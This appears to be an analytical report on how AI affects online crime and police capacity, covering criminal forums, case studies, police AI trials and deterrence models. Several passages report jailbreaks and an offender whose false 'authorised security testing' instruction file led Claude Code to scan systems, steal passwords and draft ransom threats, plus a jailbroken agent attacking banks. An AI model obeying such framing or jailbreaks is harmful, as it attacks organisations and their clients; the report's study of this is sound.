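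On the forums, AI helped most with schemes that were already automated and earned very little per attempt, such as spam websites that collect advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. One user described running a false persona with a cloned voice and, in a few cases, live deepfake video calls. Even there, many people complained that profits were falling. Google's AI summaries were taking visitors from the spam sites, and some romance scammers believed they were losing potential victims to chatbots. Others went back to writing their messages by hand because customers had learned to suspect automation.

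In programming, AI mainly saved time for people who could already code. Beginners often did not know which part of a program had broken, or even how to ask the chatbot to fix it. The researchers found no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to discover a new software flaw.

The effect is small partly because beginners rarely needed to write code. Ready-made attack scripts have circulated for years, so starting out was already fairly easy before AI. The harder parts of the business are running servers, dealing with customers and cashing out. Phishing offenders are similarly limited by the difficulty of moving stolen money.

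Safeguards also seem to have helped. Criminals advertised chatbots for crime, such as WormGPT, but most discussion of them was speculation or requests for free access. People who claimed to have built one of these products admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results by jailbreaking ChatGPT (wording requests to get past the model's safeguards). After late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week.

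In 2023, a seller with three partners offered AI-made nude images of real women for about a dollar each. Hughes and colleagues treat this price as a further hint that safeguards had some effect, since customers would have had little reason to pay if ordinary tools had made such images freely. They suggest tracking these prices over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work.

The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. Unless the collection grew, matching threads appeared about four times as often in the last seven months as before. Many forum members had adopted Claude for ordinary programming by then, but beginners still complained that they needed expertise to get anything useful from it. Posters typically announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that it made no money. This update is based on a close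 reading of 575 threads, so it is weaker evidence than the original study.

Much of the argument depends on what forum members did not post. The researchers expect that if AI brought large gains, somebody would be selling tools or guides, since these earn money and status. That is reasonable for products, but less so for a person working alone, because an offender whose AI agents do everything has little need to buy services from others and so less reason to visit a forum. The forums in the study are also open to anyone, so the data excludes invitation-only groups and private conversations. Some of the discussion may have moved to Telegram or Discord.

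The study's original data cover models from early chatbots such as Claude 2 and Google's Bard to DeepSeek R1, Claude 4 and GPT-5, and the update adds the Claude models of early 2026. The posts all predate the models that later broke into the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network in every completed run, so they can't show what offenders did with them. A beginner using those models would presumably have fewer mistakes to catch. This weakens the study's conclusion about hacking skill, but it affects the conclusion about profits much less, because most forum members were poor for reasons other than a lack of code.

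### Interviews and company reports

*AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), a report by Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found widespread evidence of a "substantial acceleration" in AI-enabled crime, particularly financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. The researchers spent four months consulting and interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*.

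The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The Turing report also says that criminals' use of AI is at an early stage, and a small activity can grow quickly and remain small. If AI's share of frauds rose from 0.5% to 2%, investigators would see four times as many AI cases, but 98% of frauds would still not involve AI. Both studies also say that much of the growth is in fraud and deception. They differ most clearly in tone. Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic, while the Turing report recommends a new AI Crime Taskforce in the National Crime Agency.

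Interviews can reveal new methods, but they are a poor measure of how common those methods are, because an investigator will probably remember a cloned voice better than a routine phishing email. Part of the proposed taskforce's job would be to collect records of criminals' AI use from police across the UK, which would help with this problem.

AI companies have more direct evidence because they can examine what an offender asked a model to do, even if the offender never posts on a forum. Koch writes that OpenAI's reports describe offenders who mostly add AI to existing methods and work faster, without gaining new abilities from the model alone. He also cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which expected only highly capable attackers to get the full benefit of advanced AI in the near term. Both accounts are consistent with the forum study.

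Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes more change among offenders with few technical skills. It says that some had used AI to develop ransomware, which would once have taken years of training. Its examples include someone who sold AI-generated ransomware to other criminals. If the business succeeded, that ransomware would be the kind of product that Hughes and colleagues looked for on the forums and did not find.

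An AI company can't see what people do with a rival's model or with an open-weight model on their own computers. If better safeguards push offenders towards other models, the company will detect less misuse even if the amount of crime stays the same. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Hughes and colleagues point out that security firms have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat, and AI companies may want to show that they catch sophisticated criminals. Their reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of misuse has happened at least once, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

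### Single offenders with many victims

In the best-known case in Anthropic's report, one person used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. Ransom demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic does not say how many victims paid.

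The offender gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It also decided which data to take, set ransoms based on the victims' finances and wrote a separate threat for each organisation.

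Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and began building new detection software. It reported no arrest. The bans probably slowed the offender down, but he or she could still switch to another company's model.

This offender was technically skilled. The instruction file covered several advanced techniques for attacking company login systems and included a seven-step checklist for each new network. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that a sophisticated attacker can now use AI agents to carry out alone an operation that might once have needed a team. The case therefore supports the idea that one skilled person can do the work of a gang, but it does not show that an unskilled person can.

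A South Korean case allows a rare comparison of a suspect's hacking before and after he started using AI. Police in Seoul accused seven people of stealing 8.2 million personal records from more than 90 organisations, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). The alleged ringleader, aged 32, at first used ordinary scanning software to find weak websites. On 31 August 2026 he began using an AI coding agent and Artex, a system that automates test break-ins. He then broke into 60 companies in 44 days, according to 何 (2026) in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*.

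| | September 2025 to August 2026 | 31 August to 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main tools | Website scanners | AI coding agent and Artex |
| Organisations breached | about 30 | 60 |
| Breaches per month | about 2.5 | about 41 |

The rate rose roughly sixteenfold. Some of the increase may have come from longer hours, weaker targets or a year of practice, but it was so large and sudden that AI very likely explains much of it. Police said attacks on this scale used to require a whole hacking group.

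A man who used AI to steal 8.2 million personal records had no formal training in computing, but he had carried out mock attacks for a security company between 2019 and 2022. *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026) presented his lack of formal training as a sign that anyone can now hack, but his case is better evidence of what AI does for a fairly skilled person.

His income may not have grown as fast as his list of victims. The group demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations. That averages roughly $7,200 each, far below the demands in the Anthropic case, and the published accounts don't include how much was paid. Small demands are consistent with Koch's expectation that cheaper attacks will reach organisations that once seemed too minor to target.

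By 23 October, ten days after the last of the 60 break-ins, police had the ringleader in custody and had passed his case to prosecutors. They were still questioning the other six suspects. According to 何, only 15 organisations, about a sixth of those affected, had reported damage when police announced the case. The investigation uncovered dozens of offences that might otherwise have gone unrecorded.

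Police had less success with another set of attacks in South Korea. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that someone used Artex against at least seven financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, exposing the data of at least 68,000 people. The country's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI now let people without special skills hack easily. The security company CrowdStrike thought the attacker might be a single Chinese speaker who wanted money. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that by 8 October, police had not identified anyone or ruled out an organised group. Most of the 28 internet addresses they had traced served only to hide the attacker's location.

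The attacker left a clue by asking an AI tool to draft a security researcher's CV, with an age, a university and a home town in China. The details were inconsistent and may be false. Still, AI tools can record a great deal about an offender's work and mistakes, and police may be able to obtain those records. But one company's records may not be enough. CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and xAI, so each developer could have seen at most part of the operation.

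Both Korean cases involved Artex, and police found the suspect who was within their reach. This may mean that a suspect's location matters more than the tools used, which would fit the gap in German clearance rates between domestic cases and all others. But the bank investigation was only about a week old, so it is too early to conclude much from the comparison.

Some recent offenders seem to have had much less skill. In Japan, a 15-year-old faces charges of obstructing business for allegedly using ChatGPT to develop software that attacked an anime company and deleted 46,812 accounts, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026). In Europe, a French speaker with little technical ability sent 1,801 plain-language orders to a jailbroken AI agent over nine days. The agent attacked more than 50 banks, insurers and town halls, and the operator obtained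 10 gigabytes of stolen data, according to Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*.

If that account is accurate, it is the strongest evidence here against the forum study's conclusion about beginners, because the agent wrote the attack programs itself. But the account is a short news report of an investigation by SOCRadar, a security company, and it does not establish how many of the 50 targets the agent broke into. The operator was also easy to expose, because he had left his orders and the stolen data on an open server, which is how researchers learned of the campaign.

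Attempts like these cost little. Another hacker allegedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies' websites, and researchers put the cost of the campaign at about $5,000, or less than $50 per company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is below the $168 median cost of breaking into Zero Energy, but websites can be much easier targets than a hardened company network. Attacks have also become faster. Google's researchers described one in which an AI system stole thousands of logins in under six hours with hardly any human involvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026).

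These are all detected cases, so they are a poor sample of AI-amplified offenders. Suppose 100 careful and 100 careless people commit crimes with AI, and investigators discover 2% of the careful group and 20% of the careless group. Investigators would then know of 2 careful offenders and 20 careless ones, so about nine in ten known offenders would be careless, compared with half of all offenders. Journalists add a different bias by choosing cases with many victims or a very young suspect.

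The cases show that one person can reach dozens of organisations within weeks, but not how many such offenders exist. Even a few hundred people like the alleged Seoul ringleader could commit thousands of break-ins a month. Neither the forum study nor the small share of complaints that mention AI rules this out for late 2026.

### More software flaws and more exploited ones

Hackers often break into computer systems through vulnerabilities, flaws in software that let someone bypass its security. Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities from January to mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

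If the share of recorded flaws that are exploited stays steady, the number exploited rises with the total. At 1.4%, it is 700 out of 50,000 recorded flaws and 1,400 out of 100,000. The share would have had to fall to 0.7% for the number to stay at 700.

A company's risk can grow faster than the number of flaws if its staff can't fix more of them. A hypothetical company has time to fix 800 flaws a year and does not know in advance which ones attackers will use.

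| | Before | After flaws double |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws in the company's software | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Flaws that attackers exploit (1.4%) | 14 | 28 |
| Flaws the company fixes in time | 800 | 800 |
| Exploited flaws left open | about 3 | about 17 |

The number of dangerous gaps rises sixfold when the number of flaws doubles. Real companies do better than this example because they install many fixes automatically and deal first with flaws that attackers are known to use. The smallest firms, which may have nobody in charge of updates, are probably closest to it.

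These figures are only indirect evidence about crime. Many of the newly recorded flaws had presumably existed for years, and finding them lets software makers repair them before criminals use them. Counting exploited flaws does not measure the number of victims, since a single flaw may have one victim or a million. The 1.4% includes only exploitation that somebody noticed, and it does not separate attackers who used AI from those who did not. The percentage could rise, since attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in the autumn.

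The PHP scare of October 2026 shows how much the number of victims can depend on how defenders respond. PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to write working exploits before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

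By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days is a short time, and a careful intruder might stay hidden for months. The quick fixes and closures may also have prevented attacks. Even so, the first days went much better than many had feared, although the flaws were public and affected much of the web, and AI could help attackers exploit them.

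## Trials and deployments of AI in policing

The alleged Seoul ringleader broke into companies about sixteen times as fast once he had AI tools. Police have not shown a gain of that size for a whole investigation, although some individual tasks are now far faster. Governments and companies that promote the tools report the largest gains. Independent researchers who timed officers found that the tools either saved no time or created extra work.

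### PoliceAI and the 70 tools

On 10 June 2026, the government launched PoliceAI, a national centre that tests AI tools and helps police forces in England and Wales adopt them. It has £75 million over three years, according to the official announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026), and about 50 staff, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council statement *New AI centre to free up frontline time*. In 2026–27, up to ten forces are due to pilot tools that sort and summarise digital evidence and help with disclosure, the prosecution's duty to share material that might help the defence. All forces should get the tools in 2027.

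Ministers expect the wider £140 million technology programme to free about six million police hours a year by 2028, according to Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year*. The policing minister said the eventual gain would be equivalent to 3,000 extra officers. That is about 1.3% of the police workforce, or 13% of the officers in investigation roles if every freed hour went to them. The estimates of hours and officers are both forecasts by the programme's promoters, and most forces have yet to use the tools.

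Researchers led by Northumbria University found 70 AI tools across the criminal justice system of England and Wales. Only 27 were in live use, and about 34 were in trials or pilots. Of the 70, 41 can analyse material and 28 can generate new content, according to Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*. The researchers saw value in transcription, crime analysis and redaction (removing private details from files), but only where the tool was matched to a defined problem and properly evaluated. The total doesn't reflect how much each tool is used, so a tool in one force counts the same as a tool in forty.

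The National Policing Institute's *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) describes an April 2026 roundtable of 13 US agencies. It reports that 83% of the agencies had formally deployed at least one AI tool and 44% had done no AI-specific training. The agencies were invited and mostly came from the West Coast, so they are not a national sample. Microsoft hosted the event and helped pay for it. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 13, but they match 15 and 8 out of 18, so the institute may have counted participants, some of them from the same agency.

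### Sorting, searching, translating and tracing

The British government is spending £16.5 million on contact between police and the public, including software that transcribes calls, sorts the non-emergency ones and links crime reports to find patterns in demand. Its announcement doesn't say how much time the software has saved or how many cases it has helped solve. By about 2019, British fraud analysts already had an algorithm that scored reports, so a fair test would compare any new tool with that algorithm rather than with sorting by hand.

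The most striking claim is that police in one kidnapping case used AI to review 800 hours of video in three hours. An early guilty plea followed. One person watching at normal speed would have needed 20 working weeks, which makes the software about 267 times as fast. But this is a single success that the tool's promoter chose to publicise. Officers without AI might have skipped most of the footage, and the announcement doesn't report what the software missed or how long people spent checking its results. The plea may have saved as much work as the search did, because it avoided a trial.

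Official estimates cover more cases. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, Katz (2026) reported for the government that AI-supported tools for investigating organised exploitation had produced over £42 million in "opportunity savings", presumably the value of staff time freed for other work rather than money returned to police budgets. One transcription tool saved an estimated 33,000 investigator hours. The government equates a million hours of redaction work with about 550 full-time staff, so 33,000 hours is about 18 people's work for a year, which is useful for a specialist team but small for a national police service. The letter mentions no control group for either estimate.

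The evidence on translation is another example supplied by a promoter. Police used AI to translate data equivalent to half a million e-books "instantly", which led to the arrest of an organised crime gang. The AI plausibly mattered, since no force could pay people to translate that much. The time saved on evidence for court will be smaller, because somebody still has to check the passages that prosecutors rely on.

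Of these tasks, cryptocurrency tracing has the weakest evidence. Many cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every transfer, so software can follow stolen money through thousands of addresses. The record contains no names, so police generally need an exchange to identify its customer. A Home Office factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), does not list tracing among the uses with high potential or among PoliceAI's first-year priorities. Any estimate of how much time AI saves in tracing would be a guess.

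### Face recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people who walk past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. It has the best official counts of any police AI tool. London's Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests with it between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The cameras scanned over three million faces and produced ten false alerts, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Eight of the ten involved black people, but the force considered the number too small to establish bias.

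The Metropolitan Police also publishes a log of each live facial recognition (LFR) session, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). In the first four sessions of the year, the cameras ran for about 22 hours and scanned roughly 61,000 faces. They produced 33 alerts, which led to 15 arrests.

An arrest count does not show how many of these people police would have caught anyway, or whether crime fell. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) reports that crime in Croydon fell 10.5% during a six-month pilot with fixed cameras. This is the force's own before-and-after comparison, so other changes in Croydon could account for the fall. A University of Cambridge study in Essex found no noticeable effect on crime, according to Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology.

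Tests of accuracy have also produced different results. The National Physical Laboratory found that Essex Police's facial recognition system recognised 89% of people on the watchlist, while Cambridge researchers found it recognised just over half, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. Different test conditions and settings may explain the gap. Essex Police paused the cameras after the Cambridge team found racial bias, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The laboratory had found a difference between groups, but it was not statistically significant.

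Whatever its accuracy, live facial recognition helps only when police have a photograph of the person they want and that person walks past a camera. Police could use it to catch a fraudster who has skipped a court date in London, but not to find an unidentified one in another country.

### Writing reports

Report writing is the task that has been tested in a proper controlled trial. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested Draft One, a product from the body-camera company Axon that turns recorded speech into a draft report for the officer to edit. Axon had publicised a police officer's statement that Draft One cut report-writing time by 82%. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission.

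The trial found no significant difference in how long reports took. A few reports stayed open for a very long time, which makes the simple average unreliable. The most informative estimate, on a logarithmic scale, is a saving of about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly a 20% saving to a 20% loss. The trial is therefore consistent with a modest saving but not with one near 82%. A second analysis, of 6,084 reports over a full year, also found no significant effect.

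One likely reason is that the narrative is only part of a police report. Officers must also enter details of every person they spoke to and every item they collected, and many already used templates for common offences. The trial used GPT-4, which is now very old, and a 2026 model would probably write a better draft. But officers would still have to enter the data themselves unless the records system let the model fill in the forms.

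Later tests have not supported the claim that Draft One saves officers time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped it after a three-month trial because it saved no significant time, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Adams said in the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that more agencies had since replicated the result. About half of the Manchester officers who used the tool believed it had saved them time, so officers' impressions are poor evidence of whether it does.

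Axon told Proof News for *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes a report. Manchester's reports took about 55 minutes on average before the trial, so Axon's figure would be a 40% saving there, half of what the company had advertised.

*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that an AI tool increased the expected workload of police in Hertfordshire, England, by 18.5 minutes per incident. The tool drafted a witness statement in two or three minutes after a video call with a domestic abuse victim, but officers then had to check for invented details, such as a physical description that the victim had never given. Only 11% of the calls needed a statement, so even a perfect tool would have saved little time overall.

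The Hertfordshire study was not a randomised trial, and it covered the first version of the tool, which the developers have since rebuilt. Some of the extra time may reflect more careful interviews. Officers with dyslexia or other writing difficulties thought they saved the most time, while experienced writers spent longer on corrections.

AI might still be worthwhile if it made reports better. Adams and others tested this by asking 92 senior officers to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. The raters saw no overall difference in quality but scored the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. The effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group. Because the study used six measures, one result this strong could be due to chance, although all six pointed in the same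 direction. Even so, the raters approved about 22% of reports both with and without AI.

### The bottleneck sum

Suppose a case takes 100 hours of staff time, 20 of which go on searching phones and video. If AI makes the search ten times faster, it takes two hours and the whole case takes 82. The same staff can then handle 100/82 = 1.22 times as many cases, a gain of 22%. If the search had taken 80 of the 100 hours, the case would shrink to 28 hours and capacity would rise to 3.57 times its old level. The general formula is:

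capacity multiplier = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it becomes.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 267 times faster (the kidnapping footage) | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 4.93 | 5.00 |

When the task is a fifth of the work, going from ten times faster to 267 times faster adds only three percentage points. It matters much more how many tasks AI can take on. Axon's chief executive told investors that at least half of a police department's workload is probably automatable, according to Proof News. If exactly half were, capacity would at most double. (The president of a sheriff's deputies' union called the claim absurd.)

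Time spent checking the results reduces the gain. If an officer spends eight hours verifying what the two-hour search found, the case takes 90 hours and capacity rises by 11% instead of 22%.

With the same number of staff, a one-off gain of 22% would absorb less than two years of growth in offences at 11% a year, the latest rate for household fraud. At 3.2% a year, the average since 2017, it would absorb about six years of growth. A 3.57-fold gain would absorb 12 years of growth at the higher rate and 40 at the lower one. Police could absorb more growth if the tools kept improving, but each improvement would have to apply to new parts of the job.

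The formula also assumes that time saved on one task can be spent on any work that remains, but detectives can't use their saved time to hear trials. If AI lets them prepare 12 cases a month for a court that can hear 10, the backlog grows by two cases a month.

### The steps AI speeds least

Cooperation with foreign authorities probably gains the least from AI, because writing requests faster does not make those authorities answer sooner. Police still have to send officers to the right address to make an arrest, and face recognition helps only with suspects already on a watchlist. Criminal trials still have to wait for court time.

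AI's effect on disclosure work is less clear. PoliceAI's pilots could make it much quicker to find relevant messages on a seized phone, but AI also creates new material to disclose. In Hertfordshire, an officer whose case went to court would probably have had to tell prosecutors about at least three additional documents, including the first transcript and any amended version, and then redact and supply them on request.

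Linking reports can reduce all of these steps at once. Suppose ten forces would each spend 100 hours on a fraud, and software finds that one person committed all ten. A single investigation with ten victims might take 200 hours instead of 1,000, with one arrest and one trial. The table shows that a tool that speeds up only part of each case could not achieve this fivefold gain. There is no such gain if ten different people committed the frauds.

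### What holds the police back, and what helps them

Police procurement can take years. The Home Office planned to replace the Police National Computer, which dates from 1974, by 2020. By 2021 the cost of the replacement had risen 68% to £1.1 billion, and it was still not operational in 2026, according to RUSI's *Police.AI*. The government abandoned an attempt to modernise a second system, the Police National Database, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). Small tools can be introduced faster. A deputy at one agency from the American roundtable built a transcription program for interviews over two weekends, and it is now in use.

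Officers may also fail to catch an AI tool's errors. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University planted mistakes in police reports, experienced officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, which describes the experiment, notes that the officers had no training in editing AI text.

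More accurate tools will not necessarily solve this problem, because people may check them less carefully. If a tool is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch nine errors in ten, 1% of its outputs contain an uncorrected error. If a better tool is wrong only 2% of the time but reviewers catch just one error in five, 1.6% of its outputs do. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reports that the Northumbria researchers also stress the risk that errors can build up when one tool feeds another. If three tools in a row are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time.

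Prosecutors in King County, Washington, warned officers about an AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. A defence lawyer could bring up such a mistake whenever the officer who signed the report testifies, possibly for years. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out that police reports also shape detention decisions and plea bargains, so an error can do harm without a trial. According to The Good Men Project, Utah and California now require police to disclose when AI helped to write a report, and California also requires an audit trail.

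In Britain, police use of AI must comply with the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Equality Act 2010, and chief officers are responsible for the tools they choose. These laws do not rule out controversial tools. London's Metropolitan Police reports in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that it defeated a court challenge to its use of the technology.

AI could also help the police make better use of their pooled data and legal powers. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes plans for forces to share intelligence. It also describes tools, under development with the American company Palantir, that would let investigators use AI on mobile phone data. However, RUSI warns that a drive to cut officers' paperwork could leave the databases with fewer and worse entries, which would weaken the tools that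 rely on them.

### Whether to loosen the constraints

Those who want looser rules argue that waiting does harm. Mark Rowley, the head of London's police, argued in June 2026 that forces should not have to wait for legislation every time they want to use a new technology. If the government is right that redaction software could save a million hours a year across all 43 forces, each year of delay wastes that time and harms victims.

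Replying for the civil liberties group Liberty in *Police use of AI*, Cardoso (2026) agreed that a new law for every tool would be impractical, but objected that forces had spent years introducing AI with no governance or oversight. *AI in policing*, from the law reform charity JUSTICE, calls for evaluation before and after deployment, real and informed human oversight, effective redress and an independent central body. One reason to keep the constraints is to protect people's rights, since a false match or a sentence invented by AI in a report can lead police to the wrong person. There are also practical reasons. Police save no time by using a tool if a court rejects the evidence it produces, and without independent tests, Axon's 82% would still be the best available figure for report writing.

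The two sides often have different constraints in mind. Buying redaction software faster would free staff at little risk to suspects, provided someone checks the files before release. Weakening the testing of face recognition or AI-drafted witness statements would save much less time and endanger cases. One participant in the American roundtable suggested ranking uses of AI by risk, much as police already rank uses of force, and placing translation well below face recognition. That seems sensible, although translation would have to rank higher whenever a conviction depended on it.

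## Models of deterrence when police capacity is limited

Faster police work deters crime only if potential offenders notice the risk of punishment and respond to it. Economists have modelled this response since the 1960s. In their models, when offending grows faster than police capacity, each offender is less likely to be punished, which tempts more people to offend. The models rely on strong assumptions, several of which fit online fraud badly.

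### Becker's rule

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. If they care only about average gains and losses, they offend when:

gain > probability of punishment × cost of punishment

The gain here is what the person would make from the crime minus what they could have earned honestly. Becker converts punishments into money, so the cost of a prison sentence includes lost earnings and the value the offender places on lost freedom. Someone who can gain £5,000 from fraud and would pay £100,000 to avoid punishment will offend if the risk of being punished is below 5%.

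In Becker's model, keeping the probability of punishment steady costs more as offences increase, so the probability falls unless the government spends more.

### Safety in numbers

Suppose that police and courts can punish *K* people a year and that *n* people offend. As long as there are more offenders than cases, each offender's yearly risk is:

risk = *K* / *n*

If the police can pursue 20 offenders a year, each offender's risk of being pursued is 20% when there are 100 offenders and 10% when there are 200. Every new offender lowers the risk for the others, even if the police work as well as before. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) calls this enforcement swamping.

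Kleiman's example is a car park reserved for shoppers. Each of 1,000 commuters can park legally elsewhere for $10 or park here illegally and risk a $30 ticket. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, the risk of a ticket is one in ten and the average cost is $3, so nobody has a reason to pay $10. If everyone else parks legally, an offender is sure to get a ticket, so nobody has a reason to break the rule. Either situation can therefore persist with the same commuters, fine and attendant. The tipping point is 300 illegal parkers, at which parking illegally also costs $10 on average.

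Other models reach similar results from different assumptions. *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions* (Tabarrok, 1997) assumes that offenders know the true risk of punishment and divide their time between crime and honest work. When one person commits more crime, the risk falls for everyone else, so they commit more too, which in turn lowers the first person's risk. *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (Sah, 1991) assumes instead that people estimate the risk from what they see around them, so someone who sees a lot of crime is likely to conclude that punishment is rare.

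*Stigma and Self-Fulfilling Expectations of Criminality* (Rasmusen, 1995) groups several such models under the name "overload theory", including Sah's model and the one in Schrag and Scotchmer's *The Self-Reinforcing Nature of Crime*. In all of them, funding for enforcement fails to keep up with crime, so the expected penalty falls and crime rises further.

### A worked example

Kleiman's commuters all face the same choice, but potential fraudsters differ in how much they can gain. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, with possible yearly gains spread evenly between zero and £10,000. Being punished is as bad for an offender as losing £100,000, and police and courts can punish 20 people a year.

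If 250 people offend, each has an 8% risk, so the expected cost of punishment is £8,000. Only 200 of the 1,000 can gain more than that. If people respond to the previous year's risk, 200 will offend the next year. Their risk is then 10% and their expected cost £10,000, which is more than anyone can gain, so by the third year nobody offends.

Starting with 300 offenders gives the opposite result. The expected cost is £6,667, and 333 people can gain more than that. Their numbers then grow to 400, 500, 600, 667 and 700 in the following years. Growth stops when the number who find fraud worthwhile equals the number already committing it:

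*n* = 1,000 × (1 − 200/*n*)

This equation has two solutions, about 276 and 724. The lower one is the tipping point. Offending that starts below it dies out, while offending that starts above it settles at about 724.

Even at the stable high outcome, feedback amplifies small changes. If ten people who offend whatever the risk join the 724, the total rises by 16, because the lower risk leads six others to offend. Tabarrok finds a much larger effect in one version of his model, where the total increase in crime is the initial increase multiplied by the number of people in the model. That version is close to the point where the feedback would become unstable, so it is better treated as an extreme case than as a forecast.

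### Busier offenders and more offenders

Suppose AI doubles each person's gain by letting them commit twice as many frauds. Possible gains now range up to £20,000, while the number of cases and the cost of punishment stay the same. The tipping point falls to about 113 people and the high outcome rises to about 887. A group of 150 fraudsters, which would previously have shrunk to zero within a year, now grows to about 887.

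AI might instead remove a skill barrier, so that 2,000 people could commit fraud for the same gains as before. The table compares the two changes and shows their combined effect.

| Situation | Tipping point | High outcome | Frauds at the high outcome, relative to before | Each offender's yearly risk there | Capacity that removes the high outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 276 people | 724 people | 1 | 2.8% | more than 25 cases |
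| Twice the frauds per person | 113 people | 887 people | 2.5 times | 2.3% | more than 50 cases |
| Twice the potential offenders | 225 people | 1,775 people | 2.5 times | 1.1% | more than 50 cases |
| Both | 106 people | 1,894 people | 5.2 times | 1.1% | more than 100 cases |

AI could double the number of frauds either by letting each offender commit twice as many or by doubling the number of people able to offend. In the first case, each offender runs about twice the risk of arrest, and locking one up prevents twice as many frauds. An increase in offenders is therefore the harder problem for police who rely on arrests.

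The last column of the table comes from a simple condition. The high outcome disappears when:

*K* > (potential offenders × highest gain) / (4 × cost of punishment)

Before AI, the threshold is 1,000 × £10,000 / £400,000 = 25 cases. Capacity has to grow in proportion to the gain per offender, so if the gain doubles, police must handle twice as many cases. This holds whether the extra gain comes from more frauds or larger ones. The earlier estimate was that AI might raise police capacity by 22%. That would take it from 20 cases to about 24, which is just below the threshold before AI and less than half the threshold after it.

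Extra capacity can reduce the number of offenders even if it doesn't remove the high outcome. At 24 cases a year, the number would fall from 724 to 600 before AI, and from 887 to about 861 after AI.

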